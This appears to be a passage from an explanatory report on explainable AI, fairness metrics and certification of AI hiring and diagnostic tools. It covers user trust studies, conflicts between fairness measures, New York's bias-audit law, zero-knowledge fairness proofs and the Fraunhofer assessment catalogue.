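Another approach is to warn people before they start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to assess an AI that classified skin lesions. Each person saw 15 cases, with a score for the likelihood of skin cancer, a reliability score and a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

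The warning had a small and inconsistent effect. It changed how people rated individual cases compared with the group that saw no examples, but not their overall trust in the system once the researchers accounted for differences between participants. It affected how well calibrated people's case-by-case trust was in only three of six analyses, depending on how the researchers measured the AI's performance. Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples made no difference.

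Participants' calibration didn't improve with practice either, but they had little to learn from because the researchers didn't reveal the correct diagnoses. Recruiters have a similar problem, since they rarely find out how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. This may be partly due to their method. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance, which for most measures meant its performance on that person's own 15 cases. Even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70%, this distance would have varied between sets of cases. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of case-by-case trust, but only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

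### Eight sleep specialists

Experts might do better, because they can compare an explanation with what they know. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* with eight professionals who analyse overnight sleep recordings. The professionals marked *arousals*, brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing disorders such as sleep apnoea. An AI suggested where arousals began. The "black box" version gave only the suggestions, while the "white box" version also showed confidence scores and the signals behind each suggestion. The professionals used the AI either from the start or to check a recording they had already marked themselves.

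Kraft and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real arousals that somebody found with the share of their marks that were right. A perfect score is 1. To allow for differences between recordings, they divided each team's score by the score of the AI alone:

| Help | Specialist with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box, as a later check | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
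| Black box, as a later check | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| White box, from the start | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Black box, from the start | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The main finding is that explained help was about 30% better than unexplained help (0.90 versus 0.69) when it came as a later check. But the specialists' own scores differed by only about 13%. The rest of the advantage comes from the AI's weaker performance on the recording in the white-box condition. Each condition used a different patient's recording, so the effect of the explanations is hard to separate from that of the patient. The white box also included confidence scores, which may have helped more than the attributions did.

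The results depend even more on which answers count as correct. These scores compare the specialists with the clinical records used to train the AI, so a specialist who followed the AI would tend to score well. Kraft and colleagues also built a more neutral standard from the judgements of several experts. Against this standard, using the AI as a later check did not improve the average F1 score, which stayed at 0.57. The specialists found 84% of the real arousals instead of 69%, but also marked more false ones. They rarely deleted anything but added many of the AI's suggestions, and they generally added more when they had explanations.

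They nevertheless liked the explanations. They rated their trust in the white box at 8.8 out of 10, their trust in the black box at 7.3, and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. One specialist thought the AI was 95% right, but about three-quarters of the marks that person gave after using it as a check were wrong by the neutral standard. Checking also took longer with the explanations, with a median of 66 minutes for the white box and 38 for the black box.

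Still, the specialists learned something that most lay users would have missed. A chart of the AI's most influential signals put breathing and pulse at the top, whereas clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. One specialist remarked that the AI used very different data from what a human scorer normally looks at, and another suggested giving more weight to changes in brain-wave frequency. Kraft and colleagues warn that their attribution method may distort the importance of some signals, so the chart doesn't prove that the AI used the wrong evidence, but it does give the developers a specific fault to look for.

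### Explanations that users can check

Explanations work best in tasks where they direct people to something they can verify. Truss and colleagues describe factory inspectors who looked for defects on circuit boards with the help of an AI. A heat map marked the part of the board that looked abnormal. With the heat maps, inspectors found 93% of defects instead of 82%, and they worked just as fast. An inspector can look at the marked spot and see that a component is missing without understanding the model.

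Expertise helps with this kind of check, but people with more expertise don't always benefit more from explanations. Kraft and colleagues cite a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited the most from explanations, while experienced ones had no significant benefit. A plausible reason is that the less experienced clinicians knew enough to use the explanations and still had something to learn from them.

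For a lay user, a simple statement of confidence may be more useful than an attribution. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, people predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people, which helped them decide when to trust it. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect. But the confidence scores did not ensure better decisions, because a person who distrusts the AI's answer still needs the knowledge to find a better one.

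A recruiter often knows enough to check the facts in a CV, such as whether an employment gap is real. But to judge whether the gap deserves a 9-point deduction, she would need data on many employees to see how people with such gaps perform in the job.

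## Can fairness be measured and certified?

Fairness tools also need data on many people, because they compare how a model treats whole groups. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing what to compare is hard, because there are several reasonable measures and a model can score perfectly on one and badly on the others.

### One shortlist, three metrics

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply through the CV-screening tool. In group A, 50 are qualified, meaning that they would do the job well. In group B, 20 are. The tool shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones, whichever group they belong to:

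| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 5 | 8 |
| Total shortlisted | 45 | 24 |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the usual metrics for tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. For the CV tool, let $S=1$ if it shortlists an applicant, $Y=1$ if the applicant is qualified, and $G$ be the applicant's group.

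- **Selection-rate parity** means that the tool shortlists the same share of each group, so $P(S=1 \mid G)$ is equal for A and B. Here the rates are 45% and 24%.
- **Equal error rates** means that the tool rejects the same share of qualified people, $P(S=0 \mid Y=1, G)$, and shortlists the same share of unqualified people, $P(S=1 \mid Y=0, G)$. Here they are 20% and 10% in both groups.
- **Equal precision** means that the same share of those on the shortlist are qualified, so $P(Y=1 \mid S=1, G)$ is equal. Here it is 89% for A and 67% for B.

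The tool passes on error rates and fails on the other two. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a long-standing rule of thumb, American regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The ratio of the CV tool's selection rates is 24/45, or 0.53, far below 0.8, although the tool treats equally qualified people alike.

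People in different positions care about different metrics. A qualified applicant from group B wants the same chance as a qualified applicant from group A, so she cares about error rates. A recruiter may care more about precision. If the recruiter notices that shortlisted people from group B do worse in the job, she has a reason to mark group B applicants down at interview, which would undo the tool's equal treatment.

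The metrics also need different data. Anybody with a list of applicants, their groups and the hiring decisions can calculate selection rates. Calculating error rates requires knowing who was qualified, which the software company rarely learns about the people it rejected. It could use its old "hired" and "not hired" labels instead, but if those labels reflect the managers' prejudices, a tool that reproduces the same decisions will appear to make no mistakes.

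Selection rates avoid this problem but ignore qualifications. A tool could satisfy selection-rate parity while choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B.

### Why the metrics conflict

In this example, a developer can't adjust the tool to pass on every measure. If the tool shortlisted 45 people from group B to match group A, at least 25 of them would be unqualified, because the group has only 20 qualified members. Precision for group B would be 44% at best. If she instead raised group B's precision to 89% while still finding 16 of its qualified applicants, the tool could shortlist only two unqualified people from that group. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

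Chouldechova shows that the conflict between precision and error rates is general. Write $p$ for the share of a group that is qualified, PPV for precision, FNR for the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects and FPR for the share of unqualified people whom it shortlists. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different proportions of qualified people, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never shortlists an unqualified person.

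Her formula explained a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were right about the figures. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

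Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. The score should mean the same thing in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 really are qualified. Qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. Call these averages $y$ and $x$. Under the condition on what scores mean, a group's average score has to equal its share of qualified people, which gives

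$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p \quad\text{or}\quad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

Since $x$ and $y$ are the same for both groups, the equation can hold for two different values of $p$ only if $x=0$ and $y=1$, which means the tool predicts perfectly. If it doesn't, all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares. A firm that went back to human screening would face the same conflict, because the result doesn't depend on software.

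Selection-rate parity clashes with equal error rates for a simpler reason. If error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is

$$(p_A - p_B)\,(1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR})$$

which is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points, in the example. The gap closes only when the groups are equally qualified or when the tool is no more likely to shortlist a qualified person than an unqualified one, in which case it is useless.

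The firm can't use these results to excuse a tool that does badly on every metric. The results also take the difference between 50 and 20 qualified applicants as given. If that difference comes from prejudiced records, the firm should question the records before it accepts the trade-off.

### What fairness toolkits do

Developers can calculate such metrics with free software libraries, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. The user supplies a table with one row per person, listing the tool's decision, the person's group and, if known, the correct answer. The library returns the selection rates, error rates and precision for each group. It can also help change the results, for example by giving some training examples more weight, adding a fairness condition to the training or setting a different cut-off for each group. The last method would close the gap in the CV tool's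 selection rates, but US employment law forbids different cut-offs by race or sex.

The toolkits assume a user who can program, has access to the data and knows which metric to use. Programming skill may be the easiest of these requirements to remove. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software from their audit company, Eticas, that automates the bias audits New York City requires. They still found problems with data reliability, the groups audits cover and the choice of metrics, none of which a program can resolve for its user.

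Professional auditors also have trouble with these choices. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits from New York, where the auditor is supposed to divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. In some tables, the selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and people selected printed beside it. The recruitment firm's director could do the division in a spreadsheet, but she would face the same decisions about whom to count.

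A toolkit that tests only final decisions also can't show where a gap arose. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) considers job platforms on which a chatbot interviews candidates and turns their answers into a list of skills. The chatbot might credit confident speakers with more skills than cautious ones before the platform ranks candidates. The paper proposes replacing gendered expressions in interview transcripts and checking whether the extracted skills change. Someone has to design that test for each product.

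### What a fairness certificate has to fix

To certify the CV tool as fair, someone must first choose a metric, the groups to compare and a threshold. A certifier who required equal error rates would pass the tool in the example, and one who applied the four-fifths rule would fail it, even if neither made a mistake.

The choice of groups can matter just as much. Here are invented selection rates for a tool with 100 applicants in each of the four inner cells:

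| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| White applicants | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | |

A shortlisting tool can select women and men at equal rates, and Black and white applicants at equal rates, but still select Black women at only 0.6 times the rate of Black men. A certifier who checked sex and race separately would miss this disparity. Checking every combination of characteristics would soon produce groups too small for reliable figures.

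The 0.8 threshold is only a convention, and it gives odd results at high selection rates. If a tool selects 99% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.91 and the tool passes, although members of the second group are ten times as likely to be rejected.

The convention is also losing official support in the United States. It comes from guidelines on *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not the employer intends it. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that these guidelines, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies, were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. The opinion by the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) names the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate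 Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. But the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. A federal agency could therefore stop treating a ratio of 0.53 as a concern even if the tool stays the same.

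The two sides of the dispute disagree about what employers owe applicants, which no measurement can resolve. The Justice Department thinks an employer may use a test that serves a valid business purpose even if groups fare differently, and that anyone who objects should have to identify an equally effective alternative. Supporters of the older approach think a large gap between groups is reason enough to make the employer justify the test. Anyone who writes the requirements for a fairness certificate takes a side in such disputes, even if unintentionally.

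A certificate can at least disclose the choice of metric and threshold. Readers can object to either if they are told that "women's selection rate was 0.67 of men's at a cut-off of 60; the requirement was 0.8", but not if they are told only that a system is "free from bias". Some auditors publish their criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out explicit criteria for New York audits and adds governance and risk assessment to the comparison of selection rates. Forster and colleagues propose that developers set fairness thresholds in advance. The platform would have to redo its recommendations if a result exceeded a threshold, and would log smaller gaps. They don't regard this as formal certification, but anyone examining such a platform could see which differences its developers were prepared to tolerate.

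### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City has run the main test of compulsory bias audits. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the law makes the deployer responsible for having the tool checked. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere.

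The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest to get an *impact ratio*. The law sets no minimum ratio, so if the recruitment firm's tool had an impact ratio of 0.53, the firm could publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws would still apply, but a tool can't fail the audit, so the audit works as compulsory disclosure rather than certification.

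For tools that produce a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this can hide bias, because it counts only whether each score is above the median, not how far above or below. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the firm interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 18 of them are men, women get interviews at a ninth of the men's rate. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, one of the most frequent auditors under the law, which itself performs the calculation they criticise.

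According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law's rules also don't specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or some part of it.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

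These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, and two firms that use the same CV tool differently could correctly reach opposite answers. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring its duties, and *Null Compliance* is named after this uncertainty.

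Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing an audit that shows a large gap could support a much more expensive discrimination case. The published audits may therefore overrepresent employers with good results. In the audits the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, by November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. In their larger sample, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the students' 96%, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53%. Every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

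The published ratios are themselves doubtful, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and a few lacked it for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If $a$ people from a group applied, the tool selected $s$ of them, and the group of another $x$ applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

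Suppose 100 known women applied, the tool shortlisted 40, and 50 other applicants didn't state their sex. The women's shortlisting rate could be anything from 27% to 60%. If the men's rate is 45%, the published impact ratio is 0.89, but the true one could be as low as 0.59. On this basis, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. This worst case assumes that every unidentified applicant belongs to the group in question. If the unidentified applicants resemble the known ones in race and sex, the share falls to 28%.

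The law lets auditors use artificial "test data" if an employer has too few records, and 16% of the audit reports did so. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which is bound to produce similar results for every group. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a firm can publish an audit that contains no data on its own applicants. Such an audit may not reflect the firm's own results, because employers set different cut-offs for the same tool.

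Companies still made large claims. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor awarded passes even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

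### What the state comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

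According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own review procedures or consulted the city's technology office. Public officials whose job was to check audits therefore missed most of the possible faults in them, and a job applicant who finds an audit on a careers page can hardly be expected to catch more.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on areas including algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement could increase the number of audits and correct their errors, but it would not add a minimum ratio or supply the missing data on applicants' race and sex.

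### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Suppliers are reluctant to show auditors their models, but a cryptographic technique called a *zero-knowledge proof* may offer a way round this. It convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. You tell her whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

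*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes the general form. The prover knows a secret $w$ and wants to show that $w$ passes a public test $C$, meaning $C(w)=1$. For the CV tool, $w$ would be the model's weights. The test could run the model on an agreed set of CVs and return 1 if the impact ratio is at least 0.8. The software company first publishes a *commitment*, a short code computed from the weights that will no longer match if the company changes the model. The company then produces the proof, and an auditor's software checks it against the commitment without seeing the weights.

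Running a large model inside such a proof takes a lot of computing. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is a working system for fully connected neural networks, which are among the simpler types. *FairZK* (2025) can handle larger models because it derives a measure of fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, instead of running the model on individual cases. It proved the result for a model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. A model of that size is large enough for many scoring tools, but the language models inside recruitment agents usually have billions of weights.

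Because *FairZK* uses no specific data set, its proof doesn't give the selection rates for a particular firm's applicants. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* stays closer to actual use. The model's clients give the auditor a commitment for the cases they submit, so the provider can't secretly change the record before the audit.

These methods address secrecy and tampering, which both hinder auditing, but much of what went wrong in New York had other causes. A company could prove that its model treats randomly generated applicants equally without showing that it does the same for real ones. If applicants don't state their race or sex, cryptography can't supply it, and if somebody records it wrongly, the proof will use the wrong groups. Somebody still has to choose the metric and the threshold. If the company later changes its cut-off, the proof no longer describes its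 shortlist.

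## Does certification depend on explanation and fairness tests?

In a technical assessment, specialists run the tests that support a certificate. They may use SHAP to look for faults in the model and a fairness library to compare error rates, and they write up the results as evidence. The certifier weighs the evidence and reaches a verdict, which is often the only part the recruitment firm's director will read.

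Certifiers sometimes need outside specialists. The RAI Institute, which runs a certification scheme, brought in the firm FAIRLY AI during a pilot at the Canadian financial company ATB Financial to help test controls that required additional expertise.

Certification, explainable AI and fair AI are therefore partly layers of one process. But a system can be certified without any explanation or fairness test, depending on the scheme and the risks the assessor finds.

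### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The AI Assessment Catalog from Fraunhofer IAIS shows how the layers fit together. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) wrote it both for developers who want to make a system trustworthy and for assessors who have to judge one. It has six dimensions, applied here to the CV tool:

| Dimension | Question about the CV tool | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does it put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage? | Fairness metrics, analysis of the training data |
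| Autonomy and control | Can recruiters overrule it, and do applicants know about it? | Description of who decides what, and who learns what |
| Transparency | Can recruiters and experts understand its scores? | Explanations, and tests of those explanations |
| Reliability | Is it accurate, robust and realistic about its own uncertainty? | Tests on new, distorted and unsuitable CVs |
| Safety and security | Could a failure or an attack do damage? | Safety tests, IT security measures |
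| Data protection | Could applicants' data or trade secrets leak? | Records of consent and deletion, analysis of possible leaks |

The developer or assessor analyses the risks in each dimension, sets objectives that are measurable where possible, lists the measures for meeting them, and then uses those measures to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The first step includes rating the need for protection in each dimension as low, medium or high. A dimension rated low needs no further work. Reliability must be rated medium or high, because if a system's errors did no damage, random answers would work just as well.

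Poretschkin and colleagues set no general pass marks, since a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. For the CV tool, the software company would name the groups at risk, define fairness in recruitment, choose a metric and set a target, such as keeping the groups' error rates within five percentage points of each other. It would have to justify each choice, and the assessor would judge the reasons as well as the numbers. This makes the disagreement over fairness metrics explicit but doesn't settle it.

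Developers also have to test the explanations they offer as evidence. In one *sanity check*, they retrain the model on randomly assigned labels and compare its explanations with the original model's. If they shuffle "hired" and "not hired" across the 50,000 old applications, the retrained model learns nothing useful about hiring. If SHAP still gives employment gaps the same weight, its output probably doesn't reflect what either model learned. For explanations aimed at lay users, one suggested criterion is that testers with qualifications similar to those users' find them clear.

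The final verdict covers all the dimensions together. An unacceptable risk in any dimension rated medium or high rules out a positive verdict. If only negligible risks remain, the assessor should judge the system trustworthy. A risk that is neither negligible nor unacceptable is allowed only if it results from a conflict between dimensions that is hard to avoid, for example when a fairer model would be less accurate.

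Fresz, Brajovic and Huber write in *AI Certification* that German practitioners treat the catalogue as a de facto standard but struggle with its length of about 160 pages. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) also calls it cumbersome, because developers have to consult all six dimensions to check every measure for handling data.

### A failed attempt and a closer look

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried the catalogue on RIOT, an art installation that shows a film about a riot. A webcam captures the viewer's face, software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film continues accordingly. Nobody maintained the software any more, so the researchers relied on its published code, articles and documentation, some help from the original developers, and a few assumptions.

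They gave medium ratings to fairness, autonomy and control, reliability, and data protection. Transparency and safety got low ratings, so the catalogue required no test of explanations. To keep the work manageable, they examined only reliability and fairness. They considered that reliability would be certifiable after better testing and documentation. Fairness was not certifiable without significant improvements, because the system's makers had not defined the groups at risk or a metric.

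For *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the same researchers rebuilt the software so that they could test and improve it. Their first model, a reconstruction of the original, was right about 53.88% of the images. Guessing among four emotions would give 25%. But the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, and its *entropy* was 1.38. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities $p_i$ over the possible answers:

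$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$, when the model rates all four emotions equally likely. The model rated them nearly equally likely, yet it picked the right one about half the time. Its answers were much better than chance, but its confidence scores were of little use for deciding which answers to trust.

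The earlier document-based review missed this problem and found that the system performed well enough within its scope. That is a good argument for running the software as well as reading about it. The comparison is imperfect because the reconstruction may not behave exactly like the original.

The images also lacked the race, gender and age labels needed to compare groups, so the researchers generated them with FairFace, software that estimates these characteristics from a photograph.

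### The rebuilt model passes

The researchers then built a much larger model, added a third collection of photographs, and trained it on altered images that simulated poor lighting, blur and head coverings. The results were better on almost every measure:

| | First model | Rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not reported | 7.85 points |
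| Accuracy gap between women and men | Not reported | 3.56 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not reported | 45.61% |

They concluded that the rebuilt model met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. Its accuracy exceeded their minimum of 60%, and they considered the gaps between groups acceptable.

Some of the improvement may come from evaluating the models on different images. The first model's accuracy was measured on validation images from two collections, and the rebuilt model's on a test set drawn from the enlarged data. The researchers also count higher confidence as better reliability, which is only partly right. The first model's accuracy was far higher than its confidence, while the rebuilt model's accuracy, at 68.19%, is lower than its confidence of 78.7%. Poretschkin and colleagues list the *expected calibration error*, which measures whether,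 for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If both of the rebuilt model's averages come from the same images, its calibration error is at least 10.5 percentage points.

The fairness result is harder to accept. The model was right more than 68% of the time for people under 70, but its accuracy for the oldest group was over 22 points lower, a gap almost three times the largest racial one. The researchers did not fix this because they couldn't find more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They say the gap would have to close before certification for other uses.

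This is defensible for an art installation, where the worst likely outcome is that the film misreads an 80-year-old visitor. But under the catalogue's rules, the pass depends on treating the risk to older visitors as negligible, because a shortage of photographs is not a conflict between dimensions. A hospital using the same model to detect fear in elderly patients could not treat that risk as negligible. The racial gap is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because FairFace estimated the race labels, and random labelling errors tend to make real gaps look smaller.

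This isn't a pass for the whole system either. The researchers examined two of the six dimensions and, for lack of time, left out two others with medium ratings (autonomy and control, and data protection). Under the catalogue, an assessor can't reach an overall verdict without dealing with those too. The researchers also rebuilt the model, applied the pass marks and judged the result themselves, and they don't explain why 60% was the right minimum or why a gap of 7.85 points was acceptable. They acknowledge that an independent certifier would provide additional validation, and that their assessment doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act.

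The study's best evidence is about development. To answer the fairness questions, the researchers had to obtain demographic labels, and with them they found a weakness that didn't show in the overall accuracy. An outsider told only that the system had "passed on fairness" would not know about that weakness.

### What explanations can add

The emotion-recognition case involved fairness metrics but no explanation tools. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI, certification or both about what such tools could contribute. All the experts were from Germany, Austria or Switzerland, or lived there.

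The experts found explanation tools useful during development. Several had used them to detect errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible or understand their data better. The tools also helped AI specialists talk to experts in other fields. But they worked badly for lay users, and some interviewees doubted that the tools build trust, because a user who can't judge the model usually can't judge the explanation tool either.

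The interviewees disagreed about whether explanations would help with certification. Some expected them to make little difference, because certifiers can set performance thresholds instead, and because explanations of complex models are either unreliable or too complicated to help. Others, including many who had used explanation tools successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a tool that finds defects should be part of it. Even these supporters saw explanations as a small part of the evidence, alongside testing, formal verification and human inspectors.

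Two interviewees raised a more basic problem. Certifiers have traditionally assumed that a manufacturer's evidence is correct and checked whether it meets the standard. But an explanation can be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest. One tool might attribute an applicant's low score mainly to her employment gap, and another to a missing software package. If the software company submits only the first explanation, the certifier may find that it meets the standard and still misunderstand the model. Fresz and colleagues ask who should be responsible for such errors, since manufacturers can hardly guarantee that their explanations are correct and certifiers would need to know the tools deeply to check them.

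The catalogue's sanity check partly addresses this problem because it can expose explanations that have little to do with the model. But an explanation that passes may still be wrong about a particular applicant. Nearly all the interviewees thought nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies, so a certifier would struggle to set a pass mark for it.

Machine learning is also hard to test by ordinary methods. One interviewee pointed out that testers of conventional software assume that similar inputs will produce similar behaviour, so that one test can stand for many, and that a competent programmer will avoid errors that look random. Neither assumption is safe for a learned model. The CV tool might score 500 test applications sensibly and then mishandle one that differs from them only slightly. Explanations may help testers find such weak spots, even if they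 prove nothing by themselves.

The researchers recruited people through their own networks and interviewed them between January and March 2024. The interviews show what a small group of specialists expected, but they did not test whether certifiers make better decisions when they have explanations. Some industries already give explanations a formal role. Fresz and colleagues cite ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles that recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data. They note that this analysis can serve as a pass-or-fail criterion.

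### Checking the process or the product

In *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber combine these interviews with an earlier study of companies and certification experts in Germany. They conclude that certification will mainly rely on analysing the processes developers use to create AI systems. Explanation tools and formal verification can help developers build safer systems, but the researchers consider neither a complete solution and think explanations can't settle whether a model is safe to use.

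This forecast is plausible because an auditor can read a development record without deciding which of two conflicting explanations is right. But the emotion-recognition case suggests that reviewing documents alone would be a mistake, because a test revealed the low confidence. A good process audit would therefore check how the software company used explanation and fairness tests. The auditor would ask which groups the company compared, what gaps it found, whether an explanation exposed a fault and what the developers changed as a result. If the company had run no such tests, even well-kept records of its meetings would give the auditor little information about the CV tool.

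Some certifiers are trying to combine both kinds of check. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a scheme they are developing with the certification company CertX. They derived its objectives from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents, and identified 95 technical methods for assessing models, including explanation methods. Applicants show compliance through processes, documentation and technical tests. For example, they must document which explanation methods meet the system's needs and, for some simple models, name the factors that mattered most to a decision.

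The scheme has 29 objectives for transparency and 36 for reliability, but its designers have left fairness for a later stage. They also warn that programmers developed most testing software with little connection to regulation, so it is not entirely clear whether the software is suitable for proving compliance.

### Where the layers come apart

Because the schemes differ, a system can earn a certificate without much explanation, which is sometimes reasonable. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a door that opens when a camera recognises an employee's face. If it wrongly refuses someone, the guard can look at the person and doesn't need a list of the facial features responsible. The catalogue therefore allows a low rating for transparency. An explanation is more useful for a CV tool, because a recruiter can't see at a glance whether an applicant would be good at the job.

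A system can also earn a certificate without a fairness test. Under the CertX scheme, as Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe it, a CV tool could meet every current objective even if nobody had compared its results for women and men. The certificate would accurately report what the certifier checked, but the director might easily assume that it covered discrimination.

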